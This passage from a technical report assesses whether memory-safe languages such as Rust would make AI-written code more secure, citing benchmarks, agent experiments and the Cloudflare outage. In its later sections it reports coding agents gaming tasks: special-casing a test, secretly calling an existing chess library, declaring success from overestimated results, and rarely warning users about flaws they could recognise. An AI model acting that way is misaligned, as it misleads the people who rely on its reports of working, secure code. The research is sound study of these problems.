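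Some newer models were also worse than their predecessors at particular weaknesses. Working programs from GPT-4o never failed the test for out-of-bounds reads, which are spatial memory errors, but those from OpenAI's newest models sometimes did. In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues ran the same benchmark on 12 models from the GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama families and found a sharper change. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never made this error, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it in every working program. They attribute the change to newer models attempting low-level optimisations with complicated pointer arithmetic where older ones wrote plainer code.

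This finding suggests that more capable models will not necessarily stop making memory errors in C, which supports the case for a compiler that prevents them. But the finding is fragile, because Santos de Moura and colleagues caution that CWEval tests several weakness types with only one or two tasks each. A jump from almost never to always could result from a new model changing its usual solution to a single problem.

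A memory-safe language would not have prevented another regression. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek began writing code that treats a user's search text as a regular expression (a pattern for matching text), where older models had used a plain text search. An attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can make the match take so long that the service stops responding.

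### Why two studies disagree about language

Cannavale and colleagues concluded that the programming language was "not a primary discriminator" of the trends they observed. Santos de Moura and colleagues, using the same tasks, found that the risk of a given weakness depends strongly on the language. These conclusions are compatible because they concern different questions.

Cannavale and colleagues tested whether a single language, such as C, was responsible for the slow progress in security from version to version. They calculated one gap per language, averaged over all weaknesses, and saw the same slow progress in every language. Santos de Moura and colleagues agree that a family's gap evolves similarly across languages, but when they split the results by weakness, they found large differences that partly cancel out in an average. For example, Python's 4% on login tokens and 80% on data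 loading would average to a middling figure.

The main measure Cannavale and colleagues used also hides differences between languages. It was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and they drew exactly ten programs per task, so a task counted as solved if any of the ten was secure. A language with one secure program per task therefore scores the same as a language with ten. The conditional rate that Santos de Moura and colleagues used to compare languages counts every working program, so it would be 90% in the first case and zero in the second.

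The later study is more informative about the choice of language, because it has ten times as many samples per task and compares individual weaknesses. But it mainly measures the effect of libraries and habits. It cannot measure what memory safety contributes, because the benchmark has no versions of its memory tasks in a memory-safe language.

### Whole applications, and Rust

CWEval leaves out Rust, the language that a requirement would most often push systems programmers towards. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) included Rust in *BaxBench*, which tests complete web backends (the server programs behind websites and apps). They combined 28 backend specifications with 14 frameworks in Go, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust, making 392 tasks. After checking that a backend worked, they attacked it as a hostile user would, for instance by sending database commands in a form field.

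About half of the working backends from each of the 11 models were exploitable, although all six languages manage memory for the programmer. The best model produced a backend that was both correct and secure in 35% of attempts. Vero and colleagues show results by framework for OpenAI's o1, which did better in popular languages such as Python and JavaScript. It produced fewer working backends in Rust's Actix framework and PHP's Lumen, and a larger share of those were vulnerable. Vero and colleagues link this pattern to the popularity of the language and the complexity of the framework. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the disadvantage for Rust may have shrunk or disappeared.

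A more recent experiment, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), used the same 28 specifications in Python. Of the 28 backends, 26 worked, and 17 of those were also secure. With so few programs, this is only weak evidence of improvement. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) found that running a model inside agent software improved BaxBench results slightly but did not close the security gap.

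Cryptographic code can satisfy Rust's compiler and still be insecure. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) describes 240 Rust programs that three older models wrote for two standard encryption methods. Only 56 of them (23.3%) compiled, and a purpose-built analyser found vulnerabilities in 57% of those. One recurring mistake was reusing a nonce, a number that must be different for every message encrypted with the same key. The compiler accepts a repeated nonce because it is a value of the right type. The low compilation rate is weak evidence about today's agents, which can read the compiler's errors and try again, as the next section examines.

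The share of secure code also varies widely between benchmarks. SecurityBrief reported on a 2026 test of four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. Checkmarx, which sells application security products, funded the test but says it did not design it. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task targeted. On CWEval, about 66% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs were working and secure. The same model can therefore look about twice as safe on one set of tasks as on another, so a single percentage for AI-written code means little unless the tasks are specified.

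### Agents in existing C and C++ projects

Unlike the models in these tests, a coding agent can explore a project, then compile and run its code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested five recent models as agents on real C and C++ software, including the FFmpeg video tools and the OpenSC smart-card software. They chose 20 places where a person had once made a memory error, removed the surrounding code, and asked the agents to rewrite it from a short description.

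Each task came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check. Sun and colleagues then built the program and ran it on an input known to trigger the original error.

In one OpenSC task, the agent had to build a file path by adding a two-byte identifier, and the original patch had added a check that the path still fitted in its buffer. Another file in the project contained nearly the same logic. GPT-5.6 Sol copied the check when that file had it but left it out when the file didn't, and the test input then triggered the error.

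Across all 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that built and withstood the attack 91% of the time when the neighboring code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. The drop averaged 35 percentage points across the five models, ranging from 25 to 49. A general reminder to follow security practices raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate to 100% beside secure code, but only to 68% beside insecure code.

The models often wrote insecure code even though they could recognize the flaw. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the models identified the specific flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 12% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 6%, and the other three models never did. About three quarters of the models' explanations described following similar code elsewhere in the project.

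This experiment is the most relevant so far to a language requirement. The agents were among the best available and could compile and run their code, but they still reproduced memory errors. In ordinary code in a memory-safe language, a missing length check would have caused a panic or an exception instead of corrupting memory.

The percentages do not describe C and C++ code in general, because Sun and colleagues chose places where people had already failed and where similar code existed nearby. They also edited the projects to create the secure and insecure versions.

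Agents copied insecure patterns in safe languages too. In a parallel test, agents wrote 96 web backends in Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust, in folders next to other finished applications. Compared with having no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure backends by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. These effects are much smaller than in the C and C++ projects, but the comparison between languages is not fair because the C and C++ tasks required the agent to study the surrounding code, while the neighbouring applications were unrelated to the task. Sun and colleagues pooled the four languages, so the test does not show whether Rust did better than Python.

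### Flaws in AI-written software that people use

Benchmarks show what can go wrong on selected tasks. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) instead studies what goes wrong in open-source applications that AI wrote almost entirely. "Vibe coding" means describing an application in ordinary language and letting an agent build it, with little or no human review. Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces left by two tools, Claude Code and Lovable. They kept the 9,041 applications in which AI had made the first commit and written at least 90% of the commits and lines.

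They then audited 200 web applications that were live on the internet. Four combinations of AI tools and security instructions produced 11,150 raw reports, which the researchers merged into 2,125 possible flaws. An AI agent tried to confirm each one with a harmless attack, and two of the researchers independently reviewed those that remained. This left 1,186 vulnerabilities, an average of about six per application. Of the 200 applications, 91% had at least one, and about two thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity.

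The most common problems were broken access control, injection and faulty authentication, all of which can occur in memory-safe languages. One healthcare platform exposed a large amount of customer information because it did not properly check who was requesting it. A command-injection flaw let an attacker run commands on the server, which is as serious as the worst memory errors.

The audit can't show that AI-written applications are less secure than human-written ones, because Deng and colleagues did not audit comparable human-written applications. It also covered only web applications, where access-control problems are bound to be common and memory errors rare. An audit of AI-written device drivers would find a different mix of problems.

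Other field data are more limited. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 GitHub files that their authors had attributed to AI tools. It reports that 12.1% of the files had at least one detectable weakness and that Python had the highest rates. In CWEval, by contrast, Python was among the best languages. The two results need not conflict, since people use Python and C for different work, and scanners work much better for some weaknesses and languages than for others.

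*VibeGuard* (2026) reports that the Vibe Security Radar, a Georgia Tech project, had traced 74 CVEs to AI coding tools by 20 March 2026. That is a tiny number relative to the amount of AI-written code, but it is probably a large undercount. Researchers can link a flaw to an AI tool only if the tool left a trace, and flaws in many private web applications never receive CVEs. The count therefore can't be used to calculate a vulnerability density like the one Google calculated for Android's Rust code.

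### Which languages does AI write?

If AI mostly writes JavaScript and Python, which are already memory-safe, a rule requiring memory-safe languages would change little of its output. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) argue in *Vulnerability Abundance* that languages determine which kinds of flaw are possible, so the mix of flaws in the world's software shifts as languages gain or lose popularity. Direct counts of the languages in AI-written code are scarce, so the best available evidence is indirect.

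Of the 9,041 applications that Deng and colleagues collected, 8,695 (96%) were web applications. These typically run JavaScript, or TypeScript translated into JavaScript, in the browser, and a safe language such as JavaScript or Python on the server. If all of the other 346 applications used C or C++ and no web application did, 3.8% of the collection would use those languages. The true share is probably lower because some of the 346 must be in safe languages, though a few web applications may include C or C++ components.

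This sample understates the amount of memory-unsafe code that AI writes. Deng and colleagues included only applications that AI created from scratch, which excludes work on existing kernels, browsers, databases and media software, where most C and C++ is. Lovable's focus on web applications also raises their share of the sample. Professional developers use agents heavily on existing code. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily at work. They also cite Google's statement that agents generate 75% of its new code, and Google still writes a great deal of C++. The Linux kernel, which is mostly C, has a formal policy for contributions written with AI assistance.

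Most new applications that AI builds are therefore probably memory-safe already, apart from the C and C++ in the browsers, databases and language runtimes beneath them. For these applications, a memory-safety rule would do almost nothing about the flaws that Deng and colleagues found. The rule would mainly affect agents working on established C and C++ software, which is a smaller part of AI's output by number of projects. Nobody has measured its share by lines of code. That software includes the operating systems and browsers where memory errors have historically accounted for most serious vulnerabilities, and experiments by Sun and colleagues show that agents still add such errors there.

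## Does a strict compiler help AI agents write correct code?

A strict compiler helps agents mainly by catching mistakes early and showing where they are. In one set of experiments, models that could read the Rust compiler's errors and try again wrote more than twice as many working programs as they did in a single attempt. But the programs that compiled were no more likely to pass their tests than those that compiled on a single attempt, and more than a third of the compiled translations from C still failed. Agents usually spend less on the same problem in Python than in Rust, and benchmarks disagree about whether Rust is one of the easiest languages for agents or the hardest.

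### The compile-and-repair loop

When a compiler rejects an agent's code, it prints an error giving the file, the line and the rule the code breaks. The agent uses the error to edit the code, then compiles again, and runs tests only once the code compiles. If a test fails, the agent edits the code again, but a failed test often shows only that a result was wrong, so the agent has to find the cause itself.

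The function below is a shortened version of an example from Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*. It should remove a four-letter priority code from the start of a message and return whether the code was `HIGH`:

```rust
fn strip_code(msg: &mut String) -> bool {
    let tag = &msg[..4];
    msg.drain(..4);
    tag.starts_with("HIGH")
}
```

Here `tag` is a reference to the first four bytes of the message. The `drain` call deletes those bytes and moves the rest of the text forward, which requires write access. Since the last line still uses `tag`, the borrow checker rejects the function with the error "cannot borrow `*msg` as mutable because it is also borrowed as immutable". The error marks where the reference begins, which line needs write access and where the code uses the reference again. The agent can repair the function by changing one line:

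```rust
    let tag = msg[..4].to_string();
```

Now `tag` is a separate copy of the four letters, so deleting them from the message does no harm. The agent could have avoided the copy by checking for `HIGH` before deleting the code.

A similar function in C would compile. After the text moved forward, `tag` would point at the first four letters of the message body, and most of the urgent messages would look ordinary. Those bytes still belong to the same buffer, so a tool that reports invalid memory accesses would not catch the error.

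The repaired Rust function can still fail. If a message is only three bytes long, `msg[..4]` panics when the program runs.

### Checking a whole program one function at a time

In C, whether a line is safe can depend on code far away, such as a `free` in another file. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested had trouble with this kind of dependency, and often left out a length check when similar code nearby lacked one.

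Rust's compiler checks each function separately. When one function calls another, the compiler relies only on the called function's signature, which declares what it accepts and returns. If every function passes and any underlying unsafe code is sound, the program's safe code as a whole contains no references to freed memory and no data races. The next section covers the soundness of unsafe code.

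Tratt thinks this arrangement suits AI. In *Local Reasoning for Global Properties*, he writes that AI often writes individual functions better than he could, but struggles with code that requires understanding the whole program. The clearest sign, in his experience, is a large number of unnecessary checks. An agent may write a function that returns early if its list is empty, although the only code that calls it has already excluded empty lists. Anyone who edits the function later has to allow for a situation that never occurs. Such checks can also be wrong, and Tratt has seen functions that should print the sum of a list print nothing when the list is empty.

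Rust's protection against data races shows how a local check can replace an understanding of the whole program. Rust has a type called `Rc` that counts how many parts of a program are using a value, so the value can be freed when the count reaches zero. Two threads updating the count at once could corrupt it, so Rust also has a slower version, `Arc`, whose count is atomic. A function that hands a value to a new thread must have a signature that accepts only values that are safe to send between threads. The compiler rejects the call if an agent passes an `Rc` and accepts it if the agent passes an `Arc`. The agent doesn't have to read the function or know that it starts a thread. In under five minutes, Tratt converted the program that builds his website to use several threads, and it worked the first time.

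He qualifies the argument. He sees little evidence that programming languages profoundly affect software quality in general, and he accepts that AI may soon overcome its weakness with whole programs. He also expects that no language will be able to enforce every global property a programmer might want.

Another limitation is that an error found by a local check can require changes elsewhere in the code. *AdaTrans* (2026), a system for translating C into Rust, treats ownership errors differently from syntax errors. A syntax error usually needs a small edit in one place, but an ownership error often comes from a conflict between distant parts of the code, and the model may have to reorganise which part owns the data. An agent that is weak at whole-program reasoning will struggle with such repairs. If it fails, though, the code won't compile, whereas in C the same weakness could leave a vulnerability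 in a working program.

### The case made by a Rust designer

Niko Matsakis has made one of the fullest arguments for using Rust with agents, and he has a stake in the language. He is co-lead of the Rust language design team, a senior principal engineer at Amazon and a project director on the Rust Foundation's board, according to his QCon AI speaker page, *Niko Matsakis*. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, Matsakis (2026) concedes that he would naturally think Rust suits agents.

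Part of his case is that if agents make every language equally easy to write, developers may as well choose one that produces fast programs. He also finds agents very good at tuning existing code for speed, which used to require specialists. To show how popular Rust has become, he quotes David Tolnay as saying that Meta's engineers had written twice as much Rust so far in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. These figures show that people are choosing Rust, but not that it gives agents better results, and TypeScript grew faster in the same data.

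Matsakis's main argument is about reliability. He quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who called Rust perfect for agents because code that compiles is roughly correct, and he sees some truth in that. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write. Matsakis describes an agent's work passing his first few tests, then failing the next in a way he could not have imagined, because the agent had misunderstood the logic. A type rule applies to every path through the program, including those no test reaches. Rust closes a network connection when the value that owns it goes out of scope, so an agent cannot forget to close it on a rarely used error path.

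Agents can also misread their own tests. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had Claude Code and Codex build 34 chess programs. The agents tested the programs without being asked, but they ran too few games, at too fast a pace, to measure strength reliably. They typically overestimated it by 200 to 1,100 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The agents used these estimates to decide when to stop, so they declared success too early.

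Matsakis also makes clear that type systems can rule out certain kinds of bug but can't show that a program does what its user wanted. ploeh blog's *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026) makes the same point about Haskell, which is reputed to be even stricter, noting that no compiler can detect that a programmer misunderstood the customer. The post still argues for strict languages when nobody reads the code, since they make it easier to verify, but it expects agents to write mostly Python or JavaScript. Ronacher was more doubtful about the benefit in *In Support Of Shitty Types* (2025). He found that agents wrote TypeScript well, but he did not know whether they did better than in plain JavaScript.

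### How much the compiler's errors help

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3 Codex, on two kinds of Rust task that often produce compile errors. The tasks were translating C libraries into Rust and writing small tools with a library that had changed so recently that the models' training data was out of date. The models received compiler errors but no test results, and they had up to 20 attempts at each translation and 15 at each tool.

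On average, 65.9% of the programs did not compile when the models had no feedback, compared with 20.7% when they had feedback. The table gives averages across the seven models, calculated from the published results.

| Task | Feedback | Compiled | Passed tests | Passed, among those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating C into Rust | none | 38% | 25% | 65% |
| Translating C into Rust | compiler errors | 81% | 50% | 61% |
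| Using a changed library | none | 30% | 28% | 93% |
| Using a changed library | compiler errors | 77% | 69% | 90% |

The share of programs that passed the tests at least doubled, but the figures in the last column fell only slightly. The gain came from fixing programs that didn't compile, and once fixed, these were about as likely to work as the ones that had compiled at the first attempt. The slight fall may simply mean that the harder tasks were the ones that needed repair.

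The results with the changed library are encouraging for languages with less training data, because the compiler's error messages made up for much of what the models didn't know. In Python, a call to a function that no longer exists typically fails only when that line runs, so a test has to run the line to catch the mistake.

However, the experiment does not show that a strict language is better than a lenient one. Many of the errors the models repaired existed only because Rust is strict, and some equivalent Python programs would have worked without repair.

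Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a system to prevent type errors instead of reporting them. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. After each token, the system checks whether the code so far could still become a correctly typed program, and discards the token if it couldn't. In one example, a model had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` expects text. The system blocked continuations that would have passed a number, and the model added `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

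They tested the method on short TypeScript tasks with models of 2 to 34 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Type errors made up 94% of the compile errors. The method cut compile errors by more than half but increased the number of correct programs by only 3.5% to 5.5%. A model that solved 60 out of 100 tasks without the method would solve two or three more with it. The gain may be small partly because the model can't go back and change code it has already written, as the repair to `strip_code` requires.

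Most of the compile errors that AI agents hit in Rust have little to do with memory safety. In *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026), Xiang, He and colleagues gave agents 500 real tasks from 34 Rust projects. One agent, OpenHands, hit about three compile errors per task. Across the agents, 43.7% of the errors came from wrong names, missing imports and similar mistakes about how the project fits together. Another 32.6% came from types and traits (a trait is a set of operations that a type supports). None of the 13 most common errors, which made up about 84% of the total, came from the borrow checker, the part of the compiler that enforces memory safety. Java and Go compilers report most of these mistakes too. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best combination of agent and model solved 21.2% of the tasks, or 28.6%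 with a tool that Xiang and colleagues built for Rust.

### Which languages agents do best in

Benchmarks that test agents in several languages give conflicting results for Rust. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), where agents work on coding tasks in existing projects, seven of the 11 models did best in Rust. In a similar benchmark reported in *RepoLaunch* (2026), Rust was the hardest language and Java the easiest. *RepoLaunch* suggests that success may depend on how much training data a language has.

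| Measure | Rust | C and C++ | Go | Java | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks solved by GPT-5.5 (June 2026) | 93.0% | 81.0% | 61.9% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 79.1%, with JavaScript |
| Target tests passed in long tasks, average of 28 agents (September 2026) | 46.3% | 48.5% | 13.5% | 6.0% | 31.7% | 21.7% |
| Long tasks fully solved, best agent (September 2026) | 11–14% | 11–14% | 11–14% | 11–14% | 32.0% | 0% |
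| Questions answered about a project, average of five models (November 2026) | not tested | 43.0% (C), 46.5% (C++) | 49.1% | not tested | 55.3% | 60.4% |

These rankings partly depend on which tasks each benchmark includes. Xiang and colleagues found that the average fix in their Rust tasks changed about 140 lines in ten files, compared with 14 lines in one or two files in a widely used Python benchmark. A lower success rate in Rust could therefore mean only that the tasks were bigger. The samples can also be small. GPT-5.5's 93.0% is consistent with 40 successes in 43 tasks, in which case one task would change the figure by more than two points.

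The comparison that matters most for a language requirement is Rust against C and C++, the usual choices for low-level software. On these figures, agents would lose little by switching to Rust. GPT-5.5 did clearly better in Rust, and the 28 agents in *LoLBench* passed about as many tests in Rust as in C and C++. The other benchmarks also suggest that agents find C++ difficult. In *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), where agents write a test that reproduces a reported bug, success rates in all 12 combinations of model and method were below the overall average for C++ and Go and above it for Python. *RepoLaunch*'s result is still evidence against Rust. None of these benchmarks gives agents the same task in different languages.

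### What a strict language costs

In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) ran five models on the same 100 programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml (another strictly typed language), and let the agents run all the tests. Accuracy depended little on the language, except that one small model did much worse in OCaml. Token use varied more. On the same problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 1.16 times as many tokens in Rust as in Python, GPT-5.5 1.36 times as many and GLM-5.2 1.57 times as many.

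Those ratios describe a typical problem, but a budget also has to cover problems that use unusually many tokens. Dividing each model's total tokens by the number of problems it solved gives a different result for Sonnet, which used about a quarter fewer tokens per solved problem in Rust than in Python, while GPT-5.5 used about a third more in Rust.

Scarcer training data is a plausible reason for the extra tokens. A large public collection of source code that Wu and colleagues cite contains about 200 GB of Python but only 12 GB of Rust. However, it contains about as much Java as Python, and GPT-5.5 still needed 1.30 times as many tokens in Java, so something other than the amount of data must contribute, perhaps the extra declarations that typed languages require or the time spent satisfying the compiler. In 19% of the Rust problems, GPT-5.5 worked out its ideas in Python before writing the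 final program.

Compiler errors don't help an agent that can't understand them. Gemma, a smaller model, repeatedly got stuck when writing OCaml, where compile errors caused 92% of its failed attempts. On one problem it tried 14 times, sometimes resubmitting exactly the same code. Once it identified the error, its original algorithm passed every test.

Other experiments also found that strict languages cost more. Endoh's *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* tested the agent by having it build a simplified version of Git, the version-control program, in 13 languages. Ruby, Python and JavaScript were the fastest and cheapest. Statically typed languages, which check types before the program runs, took 1.4 to 2.6 times as long and cost more. InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* (2026) reports that the experiment had 600 runs and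 that Endoh helps develop Ruby. Endoh's task and the contest problems were small, so they gave a compiler few chances to catch mistakes that span several files.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues found that the loop of compiling each complete file and trying again also added an average of 233 seconds per task, an increase of 283% over a single attempt. They reduced the added time to 135 seconds by checking the program while the model was still writing it. Their tool fills in the unfinished parts with placeholders, runs the ordinary Rust compiler and stops the model if an error can no longer be avoided. It typically found such errors about a third of the way through the file. It also reduced the share of programs that did not compile from 20.7% to 13.1%.

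These costs are small compared with those of very unusual languages. Acher and Jézéquel had agents build a working chess engine in each of 17 languages, including COBOL and Brainfuck, a joke language with eight commands. The researchers estimate that a first version cost about $2 to $30 in a mainstream language and $60 to $480 in the harder ones. Only engines in mainstream compiled languages reached the highest playing strength. The study was not a controlled experiment, so its results can't be used to rank Rust against C++ or Java. Still, the cost of a strict mainstream language seems modest, especially for software that will run for years.

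### Code that compiles and still fails

On 18 November 2025, a panic in Rust code caused a worldwide outage at Cloudflare, a company whose servers handle traffic for many websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused a query to return duplicate rows. The duplicates more than doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's bot-detection software reads every few minutes. The file listed the features that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a visitor is a bot. The software reserved memory for 200 features, far more than the about 60 in use, but the new file exceeded that limit.

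The Rust code correctly checked the limit and produced an error value. It then called `unwrap()`, which returns the value if an operation succeeded and panics if it failed. The panic stopped the software from handling requests, and visitors to the affected sites saw error pages. Most traffic recovered by 14:30, and all systems were normal by 17:06.

The panic was a controlled stop that corrupted no memory, but it happened on many machines at once and caused an outage. Cloudflare was also running an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real people. Both versions should have rejected the new file and kept using the previous one. Cloudflare's remedies included checking its own configuration files as strictly as users' input. It later built Snapstone, a system that releases such files gradually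 and automatically reverses the change if problems appear.

Nothing in the company's account suggests that AI wrote the code, but an agent could easily write the same line. The compiler requires the programmer to handle a possible error, but it accepts `unwrap()` as handling it.

An audit of published Rust packages also found panics. Sergei G (2026), in *rust-in-peace*, used AI agents to search popular packages and some larger programs for vulnerabilities, and reported a problem only if he could trigger it in the running code. The audit confirmed 63 findings. He sent 71 reports to maintainers, who had resolved 33 of them by the time he posted the results to the open-source security mailing list oss-security in August 2026. The findings included two bugs in Chromium's Rust image code and six in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

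Many of the problems he lists aren't memory errors. They include inputs that caused panics or made an algorithm so slow that it could stall a service, and ordinary logic errors. But the list also has soundness flaws and cases where code truncated a large integer to a smaller type and then passed it to unsafe code, where a wrong length can corrupt memory. The post doesn't give the number of findings in each category or the amount of code the agents searched, so it can't be used to estimate vulnerability density. It does show that AI has made flaws in Rust software easy to find, even in packages two or three dependency layers below the program people install.

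### Do agents silence the compiler?

An agent that aims only to make compiler errors disappear can take shortcuts with very different consequences. It can copy data to avoid a borrowing conflict, call `unwrap()` instead of handling a failure, or move the code into an `unsafe` block.

Copying is often harmless. The repair to `strip_code` copies four letters, and many Rust programs copy small values for simplicity. Matsakis thinks Rust can tolerate somewhat more explicit copying now that agents do the typing. But large copies waste time and memory, and a copy can change what the program does. Suppose an agent can't get write access to a customer's account because another part of the function is still reading the list of accounts. If the agent copies the account, subtracts a payment from the copy and never puts the copy back, the program compiles but the customer's balance stays the same. A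 test that checks the balance would catch this error, but the borrow checker can't.

There is little evidence of how often agents take these shortcuts. In the summary of his June 2026 talk, *RIIIR*, Matsakis says agents fail to make the best use of Rust's idioms. This fits with agents satisfying the compiler without designing the code well, but it is one expert's impression. The agents Acher and Jézéquel studied sometimes evaded a rule outright, and a few built a "chess engine" that called an existing chess library. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found only two cases of cheating in 2,000 runs, both by GPT-5.5, which wrote a special case to pass one test.

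Teams can block some of the shortcuts automatically. Clippy, Rust's standard code-checking tool, has an optional rule that rejects `unwrap()`, although an agent can still use another call that panics. A single line at the top of a package makes the compiler reject all unsafe code in it. This ban matters most for memory safety, because a mistake in an `unsafe` block can break the guarantee for the whole program, while copies and panics leave it intact. Some projects can't adopt the ban because their code needs unsafe operations.

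## Why does some code have to be unsafe, and can it be contained?

Operating systems, memory allocators and programs that call C libraries perform operations that a compiler cannot check, because their safety depends on facts that are not in the source code. Rust makes programmers put these operations in blocks marked unsafe, which they can wrap in functions that ordinary code can call safely. This has worked well in Android. About 4% of its Rust code is in unsafe blocks, and Google has found one memory vulnerability there. Rust packages that wrap C libraries have a worse record. In 19 widely used packages, most of them such wrappers, AI agents found 213 flaws that lead to undefined behaviour.

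### What the compiler cannot check

The simplest case is a device register. Many small computers send a character through a serial port when a program writes a byte to a particular address, because the processor routes that address to the port and not to memory. In Rust the write might look like this:

```rust
let port = 0x1000_0000 as *mut u8;
unsafe { port.write_volatile(b'A') };
```

Here `port` is a raw pointer. Like a C pointer, it is an address with no owner or lifetime. The code is correct if the board's serial port is at that address, but on another board it may overwrite a byte of other data. The correct address is given only in the hardware manual, which the compiler has no access to.

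Other low-level jobs depend on similar facts:

| Job | What the program does | What the compiler cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing memory with hardware | gives a network card the address of a buffer, which the card fills on its own | that the card has finished before the program reads or frees the buffer |
| Allocating memory | divides a large region into blocks and hands them out | that no two live blocks overlap, and that no pointer to a freed block is still in use |
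| Switching between threads | saves one thread's processor registers and loads another's | that the saved values are intact and point to a valid stack |
| Compiling code just in time | writes machine instructions into memory and jumps to them | that the instructions are correct and respect the program's types |
| Keeping a doubly linked list | links each item to the ones before and after it | that no pointer still leads to an item after its removal |
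| Calling C | passes pointers to a function in another language | how long the function keeps a pointer, who frees the memory, and what values it can return |

Calls into C are hard to avoid because so much existing software is written in C. *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024) notes that Rust developers who work with such software have to use unsafe features. Even a return value can cause undefined behaviour, because Rust's true-or-false type has only two valid bit patterns, 0 and 1, and a C function might return 2 where the Rust declaration promises that type.

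Some entries in the table are easier to avoid than others. A programmer can write a doubly linked list in safe Rust by storing the items in an array and using positions instead of pointers, though this is clumsier and sometimes slower. The compiler is also improving. Vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, used to need an unsafe block around every call, because using one that the processor lacks is undefined behaviour and the compiler did not track which ones a function required. The compiler has tracked this since version 1.87. However, Davidoff (2026) explains in *Safe SIMD in Rust, even on the inside* that the change only moved the unsafe call up one level, because a program still has to establish that the processor supports the instructions.

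Garbage-collected languages such as Java only move these operations into the system that runs the program, where application programmers don't see them. Vander Stoep calls a ban on unsafe code unworkable for operating systems, whose purpose is to do this work.

Some critics say that a language with such an exemption isn't memory-safe at all. According to Sarnacki, the creator of Fil-C has called Rust memory-unsafe for this reason, and Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, titled a proposal for a checked version of Zig "actually memory safe (unlike Rust)". These critics are right about the rules, since an unsafe block can corrupt anything in the program. But Fil-C also relies on trusted code in its compiler and garbage collector. The safety of both Rust and Fil-C depends on how much trusted code there is and how often it is wrong.

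### What an unsafe block permits

Rust's handbook on unsafe code lists five operations that safe code can't perform. Inside an unsafe block, a program can follow a raw pointer, call a function marked `unsafe` (including any C function), read or change a global variable that several threads might share, and read a field of a union, which stores values of different types in the same bytes. A programmer can also use the `unsafe` keyword to declare that a type has a property the compiler can't check, such as being safe to send to another thread.

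All the other checks stay on. The compiler rejects this program despite the unsafe block, because `push` may move the list while `first` still points into it:

```rust
let mut list = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &list[0];
unsafe { list.push(4); }
println!("{first}");
```

Types and array bounds also work as usual. An unsafe block is therefore much narrower than a passage of C.

The caller of a function marked `unsafe` has to meet its documented conditions, such as passing a valid pointer. If a safe function contains an unsafe block, its author has to make sure that no caller can cause harm. In *deepSURF*, Androutsopoulos and Bianchi (2025) accordingly hold the library responsible for memory corruption that results from using only safe functions, and the caller responsible when it results from misusing an unsafe function.

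A safe function that keeps this promise is sound. Under the strict standard described in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026), the function must be safe for every argument of the right type, in every order of calls and on every thread that the borrow checker allows. If some combination of safe calls could cause undefined behaviour, the function is defective even if no existing program makes those calls.

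### Splitting one slice into two

A slice is a reference to a row of consecutive items, and it consists of an address and a length. Suppose two threads are to sort the two halves of a list at the same time. Each thread needs a slice with write access to its own half. The obvious code, `(&mut s[..mid], &mut s[mid..])`, fails to compile, because the borrow checker sees two requests for write access to `s` and does not work out that the ranges never overlap. Rust's standard library solves this with an unsafe block inside a safe function. A simplified version looks like this:

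```rust
fn split(s: &mut [i32], mid: usize) -> (&mut [i32], &mut [i32]) {
    let len = s.len();
    assert!(mid <= len);
    let p = s.as_mut_ptr();
    unsafe {
        (
            std::slice::from_raw_parts_mut(p, mid),
            std::slice::from_raw_parts_mut(p.add(mid), len - mid),
        )
    }
}
```

The function takes the raw address of the first item and builds two slices from it. If the list has six items and `mid` is 4, the left slice covers positions 0 to 3 and the right slice covers positions 4 and 5.

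The function is sound because of its `assert!` line and its signature. The `assert!` line panics if `mid` is greater than `len`, so both slices stay inside the original list and share no item. The signature ties both slices to the original borrow, so the caller can't use `s` directly while either half is in use, and neither half can outlive the list.

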